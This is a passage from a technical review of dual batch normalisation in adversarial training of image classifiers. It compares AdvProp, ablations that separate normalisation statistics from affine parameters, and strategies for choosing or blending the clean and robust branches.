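AdvProp trains in the same way but keeps only the clean branch after training, because its purpose is to raise accuracy on ordinary images. The attacked images serve as data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training images to stop the network from fitting the originals too closely (overfitting).

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on EfficientNet, a family of networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. They used much weaker attacks than Xie and Yuille, with radii from 1/255 to 4/255 and at most five steps in the main experiments. They evaluated the networks on ImageNet and three harder test sets. ImageNet-C contains photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, and is scored by error rate relative to AlexNet, an older network. ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that classifiers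 find difficult. Stylized-ImageNet keeps the shapes in each picture but removes the original textures. The results for B7 were as follows.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Mixed training, one set | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-C, error (lower is better) | 59.4% | 56.0% | 52.9% |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

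On ordinary photographs, most of B7's gain came from the attacked images, and the second normalisation set added only 0.1 points. The second set mattered more on the harder test sets and in other networks. In ResNet-152, mixed training with one set lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.0 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.8. A larger EfficientNet, B8, reached 85.5% with AdvProp, a record at the time for training without extra data. It beat a network with 9.4 times as many parameters that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

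None of these test sets contains adversarial attacks on the network under test. AdvProp makes a classifier better at handling blur, noise and unusual pictures, but it keeps the clean branch, which scored 0.10% under AutoAttack in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

Xie and colleagues also ran clean ImageNet images through both branches and used the gap in accuracy as a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. The gap was 3.4 points for B0 and 1.9 for the larger B7. They concluded that larger networks represent clean and attacked images more similarly and need separate normalisation less. In Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152, trained on attacks of size 16/255 instead of 4/255, the gap was about 15 points. This fits the idea that larger attacks push the distributions further apart, though the networks also differ.

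The best attack strength depended on the size of the network. B0 did best with a one-step attack at 1/255, which gave 77.6% on ImageNet compared with 77.1% for five steps at 4/255, while B7 did best with stronger attacks. The exact algorithm hardly mattered. B7 scored 85.2% with PGD, 85.2% when the attack started from the clean image instead of a random point, and 85.3% when it skipped the projection step. All three are versions of the same gradient search, so these results do not show what would happen with a very different kind of perturbation, such as rotations.

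### More sets for more kinds of image

If mixing distributions causes the trouble, separate normalisation should also help with other mixtures. EfficientNets normally train with AutoAugment, which rotates, shears and recolours the images. Xie and colleagues gave those images their own set of batch normalisation layers, making three sets: one for clean images without AutoAugment, one for clean images with it, and one for attacked images. B0's accuracy improved from 77.6% to 77.9%, but B7's stayed at 85.2%.

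In *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020) used strongly distorted images instead of attacked ones in their main experiments, and normalised them separately from clean images. A CIFAR-10 network trained only on distorted images, with one set of normalisation values, scored 95.8%. Adding unaltered images with their own set, and using that set at inference, lowered the score by 1.6 points, even though those values should have matched the test images best. Merchant and colleagues think the network probably overfitted to the unaltered images because they were too uniform. When they blanked out a patch in each of these images, accuracy rose to 96.3%. Training on the same images with only one set gave 96.1%, so separate normalisation added 0.2 points.

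*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) attacked all the training images but used separate batch normalisation for simple and complex augmentations. With shared normalisation, switching from simple crops and flips to AutoAugment had lowered ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 48.11%. The paper's method trains on both kinds of augmentation and uses the normalisation for simple ones at inference. It improved both clean and robust accuracy, although it also changed the loss and the attack schedule.

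The number of normalisation sets can grow quickly. *SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses networks that can run at up to eight widths to suit different devices. Each width has one clean set and one attacked set, so a network with eight widths has 16 sets.

The largest effect comes from a study without any attacks. *UNIFY* (Tareen and Yuan, 2026) trained one ResNet-34 on five datasets at once, with separate normalisation and a separate output layer for each. It scored 99.53% on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 67.67% on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. With shared normalisation but still separate output layers, the scores fell to 91.60% and 46.19%. Sharing normalisation across very different images can therefore greatly reduce accuracy. But digits and photographs differ far more than a photograph and its attacked copy, so this does not settle whether the same mechanism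 is at work in adversarial training. UNIFY also relies on the user to tell the network which dataset each image belongs to, and a defender has no equivalent information.

### The cost of a second set

A second set of normalisation values takes up little memory. A typical convolutional layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 589,824 weights. Normalising its output takes four numbers per channel (μ, σ, γ and β), so a second set adds 1,024 numbers, or less than 0.2%. Xie and colleagues report an increase of 0.5% for the whole of EfficientNet-B7. Only one branch runs at inference, so classifying an image takes no more computation than with a single set, apart from any needed to choose the branch.

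The attack still accounts for most of the computation in training. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, count one forward and backward pass per image as one unit. Ordinary training on N images then takes N units per epoch, and dual BN with a K-step attack takes (K + 2) × N: K passes per image to make the attacked images, one to train on them and one to train on the clean images. With five steps, dual BN takes seven times as much computation as ordinary training. Training only on the attacked images would take six times as much, so the clean images add one unit per image and the second set of BN layers adds almost nothing.

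Mei and colleagues reduced AdvProp's computation to that of ordinary training. They attacked only a fifth of the images, used a single attack step, and reused the attack's gradients to train the weights. They also cut the number of epochs from 105 to 87 to offset the extra work that remained. Reusing the gradients caused an unexpected problem, because the network normalised each attacked image with the same other images during the attack and in training, and the batch statistics leaked information about the labels. Training accuracy reached 88.0% on attacked images but only 73.3% on clean ones, which should have been easier. Shuffling the attacked images between processors, so that each was normalised with different images, solved the problem.

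Fast AdvProp, which needs less computation than the full five-step AdvProp, kept only part of its benefit. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet was 76.2% with ordinary training, 76.5% with Fast AdvProp and 77.0% with the five-step method. A one-step version of AdvProp that still attacked every image had the highest accuracy, 77.5%, and took three times as much computation as ordinary training. On ImageNet-C, however, the five-step method had the lowest error, 52.0%, compared with 54.3% for the one-step version and 56.4% for Fast AdvProp.

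## Which part of dual batch normalisation does the work?

Dual BN duplicates both the normalisation statistics, μ and σ, and the affine parameters, γ and β. Xie and Yuille's argument for it concerns only the statistics, but their method duplicated both, so their results could not show which was responsible. Later experiments point mostly to the affine parameters. They also suggest that each branch simply needs some weights of its own, which don't have to be in the normalisation layers.

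### Why the two parts overlap

At inference, a batch normalisation layer applies a straight line to each channel. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, write it as y = m·x + b, where

m = γ / σ and b = β − γμ / σ

Two branches behave differently if their m and b differ, and either the statistics or the affine parameters can make them differ. In the earlier example, the clean values in a channel had a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, the attacked values had 12 and 5, and the mixture had 10 and 4.58. If both branches use the mixture's statistics, the network can still bring each group to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 by learning γ = 1.53 and β = 0.67 for the clean branch, and γ = 0.92 and β = −0.40 for the robust branch.

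At inference, separate affine parameters can do anything that separate statistics can do, but the reverse is not true. With separate statistics and a single γ, standard deviations of 3 and 5 give slopes of γ/3 and γ/5, and their ratio is 5 to 3 whatever γ is. Training can change that ratio only indirectly, by changing the values that reach the layer.

This does not settle what happens in training, where μ and σ come from each batch and move with it. That takes experiments.

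### Sharing the statistics

In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the mixed loss and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. When clean and attacked images shared both the statistics and the affine parameters (γ and β), robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. When they shared only the statistics, robust accuracy was more than 34%, matching full dual BN.

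Group normalisation and layer normalisation do not mix statistics across images. In the same comparison with these two methods, one set of affine parameters gave unstable robust accuracy, far below that of dual BN, and separate affine parameters restored the accuracy.

This contradicts the earlier finding that a group-normalised network stays robust with one set of parameters. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks. Xie and Yuille aimed each attack at one particular wrong class, while in the newer tests an attack succeeded if it produced any wrong class. That explanation is plausible and could also account for why one shared set had looked sufficient on ImageNet at 8/255.

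However, the robust branch in the shared-statistics run always used the accumulated averages, even during training. This removes a mismatch between training and inference, which can help by itself. Xie and Yuille switched to accumulated averages for the last ten epochs of training and gained 3.0 points against the 2,000-step attack in a network trained only on attacked images, and 1.6 points in the robust branch of dual BN. Gains of that size could slightly inflate the shared-statistics network's result, but they could not account for a rise from almost zero to 34%.

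The same group then looked for the smallest set of separate parameters that would work. They took ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters and no batch normalisation, and duplicated one component at a time.

| Component with two copies | Extra parameters | Clean accuracy, clean branch | Robust accuracy, robust branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (mixed training) | 0 | 82.37% | 0% |
| Patch embedder | 591,000 | 83.51% | 50.69% |
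| Layer normalisation scales and shifts | 38,000 | 83.63% | 50.02% |
| Classification token | 768 | 83.56% | 49.87% |

The classification token is a learned list of 768 numbers that the transformer processes alongside the patches of the image. Swapping one list for another changes only about one in 110,000 of the network's parameters, but it takes the network from no robustness to almost 50% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. Training only on attacked images gave 56.19%, so mixed training still produced a less robust network. Scale and shift parameters have no special role here, and the number of separate parameters hardly matters. Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why such a small change has such a large effect.

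### Separating each part in turn

Zhang and colleagues tested the missing case, with separate statistics and shared affine parameters. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in four ways at two radii. Robust accuracy below is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| What is separate | Branch | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (only one) | 88.06% | 7.03% | 93.70% | 0.48% |
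| Both parts (dual BN) | Robust | 82.77% | 46.19% | 61.84% | 23.14% |
| Both parts (dual BN) | Clean | 94.91% | 0.10% | 94.18% | 0.00% |
| Affine parameters | Robust | 81.86% | 44.63% | 60.02% | 23.43% |
| Affine parameters | Clean | 94.74% | 0.04% | 94.30% | 0.00% |
| Statistics | Robust | 85.49% | 42.96% | 55.91% | 10.64% |
| Statistics | Clean | 89.22% | 42.95% | 86.35% | 0.00% |

Separate affine parameters give almost identical results to dual BN on both branches and at both radii. The paper reports 23.14% for dual BN at 16/255 in one place and 22.51% in another, so differences of less than a percentage point mean little.

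Separate statistics do less than separate affine parameters, but at 8/255 they alone give a gain of 36 points, compared with 39 for full dual BN. Either half of dual BN is nearly enough by itself at that radius. At 16/255, separate statistics provide only 10 of the 23 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to training being harder at the larger radius. The algebra above suggests a more specific reason. If clean accuracy and robustness require networks that differ more at 16/255, the branches need differences that the measured statistics don't provide and that only separate affine parameters can learn.

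Unusually, the statistics-only network's clean branch is as robust as its robust branch at 8/255. It is also more accurate on clean images, so there would be no reason to run the robust branch. At 16/255, however, the clean branch's robust accuracy is zero.

### Training each branch with the other's statistics

Giving a network deliberately wrong statistics tests the original explanation more directly. Zhang and colleagues trained a network only on attacked images but normalised them with statistics from clean images. The clean images affected the weights only through μ and σ. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was about the same as with the attacked images' own statistics.

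They then swapped the normalisation statistics between the two branches in mixed training at 16/255, normalising attacked images with clean statistics and clean images with attacked statistics. The branch trained on attacked images had 22.40% accuracy under AutoAttack and 59.56% on clean images, compared with 22.51% and 61.84% for ordinary dual BN.

If statistics from clean images work for attacked ones, it is hard to see why statistics from a mixture should do so much harm. In the example channel, the mixture's statistics left the attacked values with a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 1.09. The clean statistics would give 1.33 and 1.67, much further from the intended 0 and 1. Yet using the clean statistics did almost no harm, while the network with mixed statistics and one set of affine parameters scored 0.48%.

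All the images in the crossed branch are attacked, however, so one γ and β can correct all of them, which is impossible with a mixture of clean and attacked images. The crossing test therefore shows that wrong statistics are harmless when a branch can compensate for them, but not how much harm they do otherwise.

### The flaw in the plot of statistics

Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the plot of 20 channels that Xie and Yuille offered as evidence for two distributions. Each branch in the plot has its own γ and β in every normalisation layer, and these affect the values that reach all later layers. The clean and attacked statistics would therefore differ even if both branches processed the same images.

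To separate the two causes, they measured all four combinations of images and affine parameters in their own dual BN network. For example, they ran clean images through the robust branch and recorded new averages. Clean and attacked images produced very similar statistics in the same branch, but the same images produced very different statistics in different branches. In every layer, the distance between the statistics of clean and attacked images on the robust branch was close to zero, while the distance between the two sets of affine parameters was large.

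Xie and colleagues used the accuracy gap between branches in AdvProp to measure the distance between clean and attacked images, but the gap also depends on what each branch has learned.

Clean and attacked statistics are surprisingly similar, given how much damage attacks do. Zhang and colleagues compared attacks with random noise of the same size on a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images. At 16/255, noise lowered its accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, and an attack lowered it to zero, yet both shifted the statistics by similar amounts. Averages over many images evidently don't capture most of what makes an attack effective. Two groups of values can share a mean and variance but differ in other ways, so the similarity does not prove that the clean and attacked distributions are the same, but it does undermine an explanation that relies on the mean and variance alone.

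### What the statistics have to match

Zhang and colleagues also used the new measurements at inference. In a trained dual BN network, they kept the robust branch's affine parameters and changed only its statistics.

| Statistics used on the robust branch | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, from attacked images | 46.19% | 22.51% |
| Copied from the clean branch | 9.16% | 9.80% |
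| Measured again on this branch with clean images | 46.55% | 24.40% |

The robust branch needs its own affine parameters, but its statistics can come from clean images. New statistics computed by passing clean images through the robust branch worked as well as the originals. With the clean branch's affine parameters, robust accuracy was close to zero for every choice of statistics. Copying the clean branch's statistics into the robust branch also removed most of the robustness, but this doesn't support the two-distribution view, because the copied statistics described the output of a network with different affine parameters.

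Walter and colleagues found a similar dependence in a different experiment. They froze the filters of a ResNet-20 trained normally on CIFAR-10 and refitted only its normalisation layers on images attacked at 8/255. Refitting the statistics alone left accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.4% or less. Learning new affine parameters while keeping the old statistics gave 14.7%, but clean accuracy fell to 23%, which suggests that the old statistics no longer fitted the network's activations. Refitting both gave 29.5% under attack and about 70% on clean images. Full adversarial training of the same architecture gave 41.6% under attack.

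When both parts were refitted, the slopes m averaged about 0.18 lower than in the ordinary network. Walter and colleagues interpret this as the network switching off channels that an attacker could exploit. The learned parameters can do this selectively, unlike the statistics. Refitting the normalisation layers around frozen random filters gave only 2.0%, so the filters already had to contain something useful. The 29.5% also limits how far we can generalise the 0% that Xie and Yuille got from similar retraining, since they used twice the radius and ImageNet, a much harder dataset.

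### Two tasks instead of two distributions

Zhang and colleagues propose instead that dual BN works because the network is learning two tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness to attacks, which compete for the same weights. Parameters used by only one branch let the network adapt partly to each task separately. If so, having these parameters should matter more than where they are in the network.

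A common design for learning two tasks is to share most of a network and separate the last layers. Following this design, they trained a ResNet-18 with one shared set of normalisation values and two final classifiers, one for clean images and one for attacked images. In a second test, they shared the whole network and added a KL term like the one in TRADES to the mixed loss, to make the network's outputs on a clean image and its attacked copy match. All the results are for perturbations of up to 16/255.

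| Network | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 93.70% | 29.86% | 0.48% |
| Dual BN, robust branch | 61.84% | 31.67% | 22.51% |
| Two classifiers, robust branch | 60.72% | 28.84% | 16.50% |
| Two classifiers, clean branch | 91.43% | 2.21% | 1.30% |
| One set with output matching | 68.86% | 33.61% | 23.60% |

The two-classifier network gains 16 of the 22 points that dual BN gains, even though every normalisation layer still receives a mixture. The cause of the six-point shortfall is less clear. The two tasks may need to separate earlier in the network, or the mixed statistics may do some harm.

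With output matching, a network with only one path beats dual BN's robust branch on both clean and attacked images. The two tasks still compete, however, and matching the outputs forces a single compromise between them. Clean accuracy is 25 points lower than without the extra loss, whereas dual BN keeps a separate branch with 94.18% clean accuracy.

Both tests are strong evidence that mixed statistics need not destroy robustness. They are weaker evidence for the two-task account, because it would fit almost any method that gives the branches separate weights or brings their outputs together. The statistics-only network at 8/255 is also hard to reconcile with the account, since the two tasks share every learned weight there and robustness is still 43%. A defender could reply that different statistics act like different weights, but that would make the two explanations hard to tell apart.

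Output matching may not replace dual BN on larger problems, since it did not in an older experiment on ImageNet. Xie and Yuille tried a similar loss, called adversarial logit pairing, on ResNet-152 at 16/255. With one set of normalisation values, it raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack only from 20.9% to 23.0%. Adding separate normalisation raised it to 35.3%. The loss, its weight, the network and the attack all differed from those in the CIFAR-10 experiment, so it is uncertain which difference matters.

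Neither account directly explains why the shared network has high clean accuracy, respectable accuracy under a short PGD attack and almost none under AutoAttack. Rebuffi and colleagues classify the collapse of their fully shared transformer as catastrophic overfitting, a failure familiar from one-step training, and show that some of its first-layer filters had degenerated in a similar way. Perhaps a shared network learns a shortcut, classifying clean images in the ordinary way and recognising the specific changes that its training attack makes. That would lower both losses without producing robustness, and would fit the finding that weaker training attacks made the collapse on ImageNet worse. This conjecture would also explain why such different remedies help, if each of them makes the network less likely to learn the shortcut.

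### What the two-distribution view still explains

The strongest remaining evidence for the original view is in the appendix to the paper that disputes it. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison at 16/255 with methods that normalise each image independently. One of these, instance normalisation, normalises each channel of each image separately. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Network | Normalisation | One set of affine parameters | Two sets, robust branch |
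|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Batch | 0.48% | 22.51% |
| ResNet-18 | Group | 14.50% | 18.30% |
| ResNet-18 | Layer | 11.80% | 16.90% |
| ResNet-18 | Instance | 1.20% | 16.10% |
| Vision transformer | Layer | 1.84% | 12.44% |

(The paper's branch labels for the transformer appear to be swapped, so the table uses the branch that has robustness.)

A second set of affine parameters helps in every row. But replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation also raises the one-set network's result, from 0.48% to 14.50%, without separating clean and adversarial images. This suggests that mixing their batch statistics does some harm. Mixing cannot be the only cause, because instance normalisation and the transformer also collapse, and neither combines statistics across images.

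In the statistics-only network at 16/255, the two branches share all their learned parameters, yet they score 86.35% and 55.91% on the same clean images. Only the statistics can cause that 30-point gap. So clean and attacked statistics can evidently move far apart when training has no other way to make the branches different, even though they were close together in the dual BN network.

Separate normalisation can also help a network already trained with a matching loss. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen trained networks against perturbations of up to 8/255, with a penalty on differences between the internal representations of clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, splitting the normalisation layers raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.50% to 47.96% in ResNet-18 and from 41.17% to 47.31%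 in a wider network. Clean accuracy also rose. Waseda and colleagues argue that mixed distributions and conflicting gradients both cause problems. But they split the statistics and the affine parameters together, so the gain could come from either.

Other work suggests that accurate statistics matter in networks with only one set. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) reports that normalising each batch with its own statistics, instead of those stored from clean training images, made attacked images easier to classify and clean images harder. Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, use a classical method that improves estimates of many means at once by pulling them towards zero, and they apply a related correction to the variances. They prove that this lowers the average squared error under attack, and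 they report higher accuracy with and without attacks. Their proof for the means treats the attack as random noise independent of the image, but a gradient-based attacker chooses each change to suit the image. Neither paper tests whether clean and attacked images need separate statistics.

No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to replicate the Zhang ablations directly. The closest recent work, Zeise and Vlaar's *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, varies how the normalisation layers train during adversarial training, which is a different question. Tareen and colleagues found that separate output layers improve the accuracy and robustness of networks that run at several widths. Their setup resembles the two-classifier test, but each output layer serves one width and handles both clean and attacked images.

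The evidence also comes mostly from small networks. The only experiments that separate only the statistics use ResNet-18 on 32 × 32 images, and Rebuffi and colleagues trained their larger ImageNet networks at a radius of 4/255. Xie and Yuille made their original claim about ResNet-152 on ImageNet at 16/255. None of the later ablations covers that combination of network, dataset and radius, so the statistics could matter more there than they do in ResNet-18.

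## Which branch should run when nobody knows whether the image was attacked?

The two branches of a dual BN network behave differently because each has some parameters of its own. In the ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the clean branch correctly classifies 94.91% of clean images but only 0.10% of images attacked with AutoAttack. The robust branch scores 82.77% and 46.19% respectively. The network can achieve the higher accuracy on both clean and attacked images, 94.91% and 46.19%, only if it has some way to identify which images were attacked. Without one, these two figures should not be quoted together as the accuracy of a single classifier.

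### The break-even point

Suppose that a share p of the incoming images are attacked. The expected accuracy, in per cent, is then

clean branch: 94.91 × (1 − p) + 0.10 × p

robust branch: 82.77 × (1 − p) + 46.19 × p

The clean branch is 12.14 percentage points more accurate when no images are attacked, while the robust branch would be 46.09 points more accurate if every image were attacked. The two are equally accurate, at 75.1%, when the share of attacked images is 12.14 / (12.14 + 46.09), or about 21%. Below that share, the clean branch is more accurate.

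The break-even point varies widely between networks. The table gives each branch's accuracy on clean images, then on attacked ones. The last row is the vision transformer from *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, whose branches differ only in the classification token.

| Network and attack | Clean branch | Robust branch | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 8/255 | 94.91%, 0.10% | 82.77%, 46.19% | 21% |
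| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 16/255 | 94.18%, 0.00% | 61.84%, 23.14% | 58% |
| ViT-B16, ImageNet, 40-step PGD at 4/255 | 83.56%, 0.01% | 77.69%, 49.87% | 11% |

At 16/255, the robust branch loses far more clean accuracy and offers less protection, so it is worth running only if most images are attacked.

These calculations treat all errors as equally bad. If an error on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as an error on a clean one, the break-even share at 8/255 falls from 21% to 2.6%.

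### Why the average misleads

Few systems are likely to receive attacks on a fifth of their images, so the clean branch seems likely to classify more images correctly almost everywhere. Suppose that ten images out of 10,000 are attacked. The clean branch would classify about 9,482 correctly and the robust branch about 8,273. However, the clean branch would almost certainly get all ten attacked images wrong, while the robust branch would get four or five of them right. If someone tampered with those ten images to get a fraudulent insurance claim paid, those four or five correct answers may matter more than the clean branch's 1,200 extra correct answers elsewhere.

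The share p also depends on the defence. Attackers who learn that a system always runs the clean branch have more reason to attack it, because nearly every attempt will succeed. A low rate of past attacks is weak evidence about the future rate, particularly since successful attacks may go unnoticed.

The robust branch makes attacks harder, but its 46.19% accuracy under attack is an average over test images, not each attacker's chance of failure. An attacker can choose which image to submit. If any one of five unrelated images would serve the purpose, the chance that the robust branch classifies all five correctly under attack is 0.4619⁵, or about 2%. With white-box access, the attacker can find out in advance which image will work.

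### Two fixed policies and one that needs information

A defender can run the clean branch on every image, run the robust branch on every image, or switch between them. Only switching requires any information when an image arrives.

AdvProp always runs the clean branch at test time. This makes sense for a system that nobody will attack, but it offers practically no defence if someone does.

Xie and Yuille emphasised the robust branch because they wanted robustness. But if that branch always runs, the second set of normalisation values brings little benefit over plain adversarial training, which uses only attacked images. Compared with a network trained that way, their robust branch gained two points of clean accuracy and lost about one point of robustness. The robust branch of Rebuffi and colleagues' vision transformer gained less than one point of clean accuracy and lost more than six points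 of robustness.

Always running one path of another network can also do better than always running one branch of dual BN. At 8/255, Zhang and colleagues' network with separate statistics but shared affine parameters scores 89.22% on clean images and 42.95% under AutoAttack when its clean branch is used. By the same arithmetic, always running that branch beats dual BN's clean branch when more than about 12% of images are attacked, and beats dual BN's robust branch when fewer than about 67% are. At 16/255, their one-set network with output matching beats dual BN's robust branch both on clean images and under AutoAttack.

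The case for dual BN as a defence therefore depends mostly on switching between branches. At the 21% break-even point, a system that always picked the right branch would have an accuracy of 84.8%, nearly ten points more than either branch alone. Picking the right branch only requires knowing whether each image was attacked. The attack's norm, radius and algorithm would still affect the robust branch's accuracy, but not which branch to use. Some defences try to infer from the image whether it was attacked. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), for example, compares the confidence of a clean and a robust branch.

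### Attacks built against the other branch

The accuracies above come from attacks built against the branch being tested. A system that switches between branches may also receive an attack built against one branch and process it with the other. No published study of dual BN seems to report accuracy in that case, so the evidence has to come from separate networks.

In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020), Benz, Zhang and Kweon attacked several versions of ResNet-50 with an iterative form of FGSM and tested the altered ImageNet images on other networks. Images built against an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled five networks of other designs 69% of the time on average, compared with 95% for images built against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained under an ℓ∞ limit. This suggests that an attack that fools the robust branch would usually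 fool the clean branch too. The two branches share their filters, which might make transfer even easier, but nobody has shown this.

The opposite case is less clear. The clean branch is so easy to fool that an attack on it may stop at changes the robust branch learned to handle in training. If so, the robust branch would score well above 46% on such images, and sending them to that branch would be very effective.

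An adaptive attacker can add the losses of both branches and search for a single change to the image that fools both, without relying on transfer. Since almost any attack defeats the clean branch, this joint search would probably succeed nearly as often as an attack on the robust branch alone. Choosing the branch secretly or at random is therefore unlikely to add much protection.

### Choosing the branch with knowledge of the test set

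Studies of dual BN usually run clean test images through the clean branch and attacked ones through the robust branch. This is a reasonable way to find out what each branch has learned, but it depends on the experimenters knowing which images they attacked.

The choice of branch can also depend on knowledge of a whole test set. AdvBN (Shu et al., NeurIPS 2021) prepares networks for unfamiliar image styles. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* describes it as adding adversarial perturbations to the normalisation statistics, so the perturbations act inside the network rather than on the pixels. A ResNet-50 trained this way has a main set of normalisation values and an auxiliary set for the perturbed features.

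Shu and colleagues chose between the sets separately for each test collection. They used the main set for ImageNet, photographs with Instagram filters and the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, and the auxiliary set for sketches and Stylized-ImageNet. Their rule was to use the main set if the collection was "close" to ImageNet, judged by how much accuracy an ordinary network lost on it. They call this measure naive and suggest replacing it with one that needs no labels.

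| Test collection | Main set | Auxiliary set | Set chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram filters, accuracy | 69.5% | 68.5% | Main |
| ImageNet-C, error (lower is better) | 72.7% | 72.4% | Main |
| Sketches, accuracy | 26.4% | 27.9% | Auxiliary |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 9.0% | 11.9% | Auxiliary |

The rule picked the better set in three of the four cases, and in the fourth the choice made little difference. But it requires labelled images from each collection and knowledge that all the images in a collection are of the same kind. A defender against attacks has neither. One attacked image can arrive among thousands of clean ones and look just like them. A wrong choice also does more harm under attack. The wrong set lowers AdvBN's accuracy by at most three points, while running the clean branch on attacked images lowers the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 46.

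### Letting an operator set the balance

Some methods let a person decide. In *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained one network that an operator can adjust without retraining it. The operator sets λ, the weight on attacked images in the mixed loss, which ranges from 0 for ordinary training to 1 for training only on attacked images. Normally λ is fixed before training. Here the training program draws a value for each image from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and uses it both in the loss and as an extra input to the network. Small added networks convert λ into a scale and a shift for every channel, which are applied just after batch normalisation. This way, the network learns to behave as if it had been trained with whichever λ it receives. It also worked at values not used in training, such as 0.15 and 0.7.

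At inference, the method chooses between its two BN branches by the value of λ, whether or not the image was attacked. Every image goes through the clean branch when λ is 0 and through the attacked branch when λ has any other value. Wang and colleagues chose this division after training separate networks at different values of λ. The stored BN statistics at λ = 0 were far from all the others, even those at 0.1, while the rest largely overlapped.

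With only one normalisation set, adjusting λ hardly worked. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, moving λ from 1 to 0.1 left robust accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255 between 61.81% and 62.62%, and clean accuracy stayed below 94%. With two sets, the same network had 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy at its most robust setting, and 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy at its most accurate. A single set also became workable when λ = 0 was left out of training, but its highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 91.5%, compared with 93.1% for two sets.

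The robust accuracies may be too high. Wang and colleagues also tested 20-step PGD and two variants of FGSM, but not AutoAttack. Short PGD attacks can greatly overstate robustness, as they did for Zhang and colleagues' network with one set of normalisation values. The 37.32% is especially surprising if it comes from λ = 0, where attacked images carry no weight in the loss. SVHN is an easier dataset, but a stronger attack might well lower that figure.

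Tareen and colleagues build on a version of this method in which the operator also chooses the network's width. Their SOLAR method gives each width its own output layer, and the operator still sets λ. Compared with a shared output layer, this raised accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255 by up to 9.01 points on SVHN and 7.71 on CIFAR-10, but by at most 1.26 on CIFAR-100. The narrowest SVHN network is only 387 KB. Its best clean accuracy was 94.01% and its best accuracy under attack was 53.08%, though the two may come from different values of λ. These figures are only 0.57 and 1.57 points higher than with a shared output layer.

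An operator who chooses the setting has to estimate how likely an attack is in the current situation, which is easier than detecting attacks on individual images. Wang and colleagues have in mind uses such as a self-driving car that becomes more cautious in hostile surroundings. However, an attacker who can tell when the system is set for accuracy can wait until then to attack.

### Blending the branches

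Rebuffi and colleagues list the need to know which mode to use as a drawback of their two-token transformer. Their remedy is to blend the separate parameters into a single set:

blended value = w · clean value + (1 − w) · robust value

The clean and robust classification tokens can be blended by giving the clean token a weight w and the robust one 1 − w. If one of the token's 768 numbers is 0.6 in the clean version and −0.2 in the robust one, a w of 0.75 gives 0.4. Every image then passes through the same network. The result is called an "adversarial model soup", after an earlier technique of averaging the weights of several networks.

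Blending only works because the two modes share nearly all their parameters. Rebuffi and colleagues tried blending two separately trained transformers, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The adversarially trained transformer alone had a clean accuracy of 76.88% and a robust accuracy of 56.19%. Giving the ordinary one a tenth of the weight reduced these to 28.72% and 8.56%, and at equal weights both were close to zero.

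They also tried running both modes and averaging the predicted probabilities, which takes twice the computation. The table shows clean accuracy on ImageNet for a transformer trained with a little more weight on attacked images than in the earlier experiments.

| Weight on clean mode | Blended token | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (robust mode) | 78.25% | 78.25% |
| 0.3 | 79.74% | 82.15% |
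| 0.5 | 81.49% | 83.24% |
| 0.7 | 83.05% | 83.62% |
| 1 (clean mode) | 83.76% | 83.76% |

In robust mode, this network scores 52.19% under 40-step PGD at 4/255, and 49.55% under a stronger combination of AutoAttack and an attack that tries many target classes. Robust accuracy falls smoothly as the weight moves towards the clean mode. A blend with w = 0.7 loses less than a point of clean accuracy, but Rebuffi and colleagues found that weights favouring the robust token gave the best compromises. Averaging the predictions gave a better trade-off than blending the tokens.

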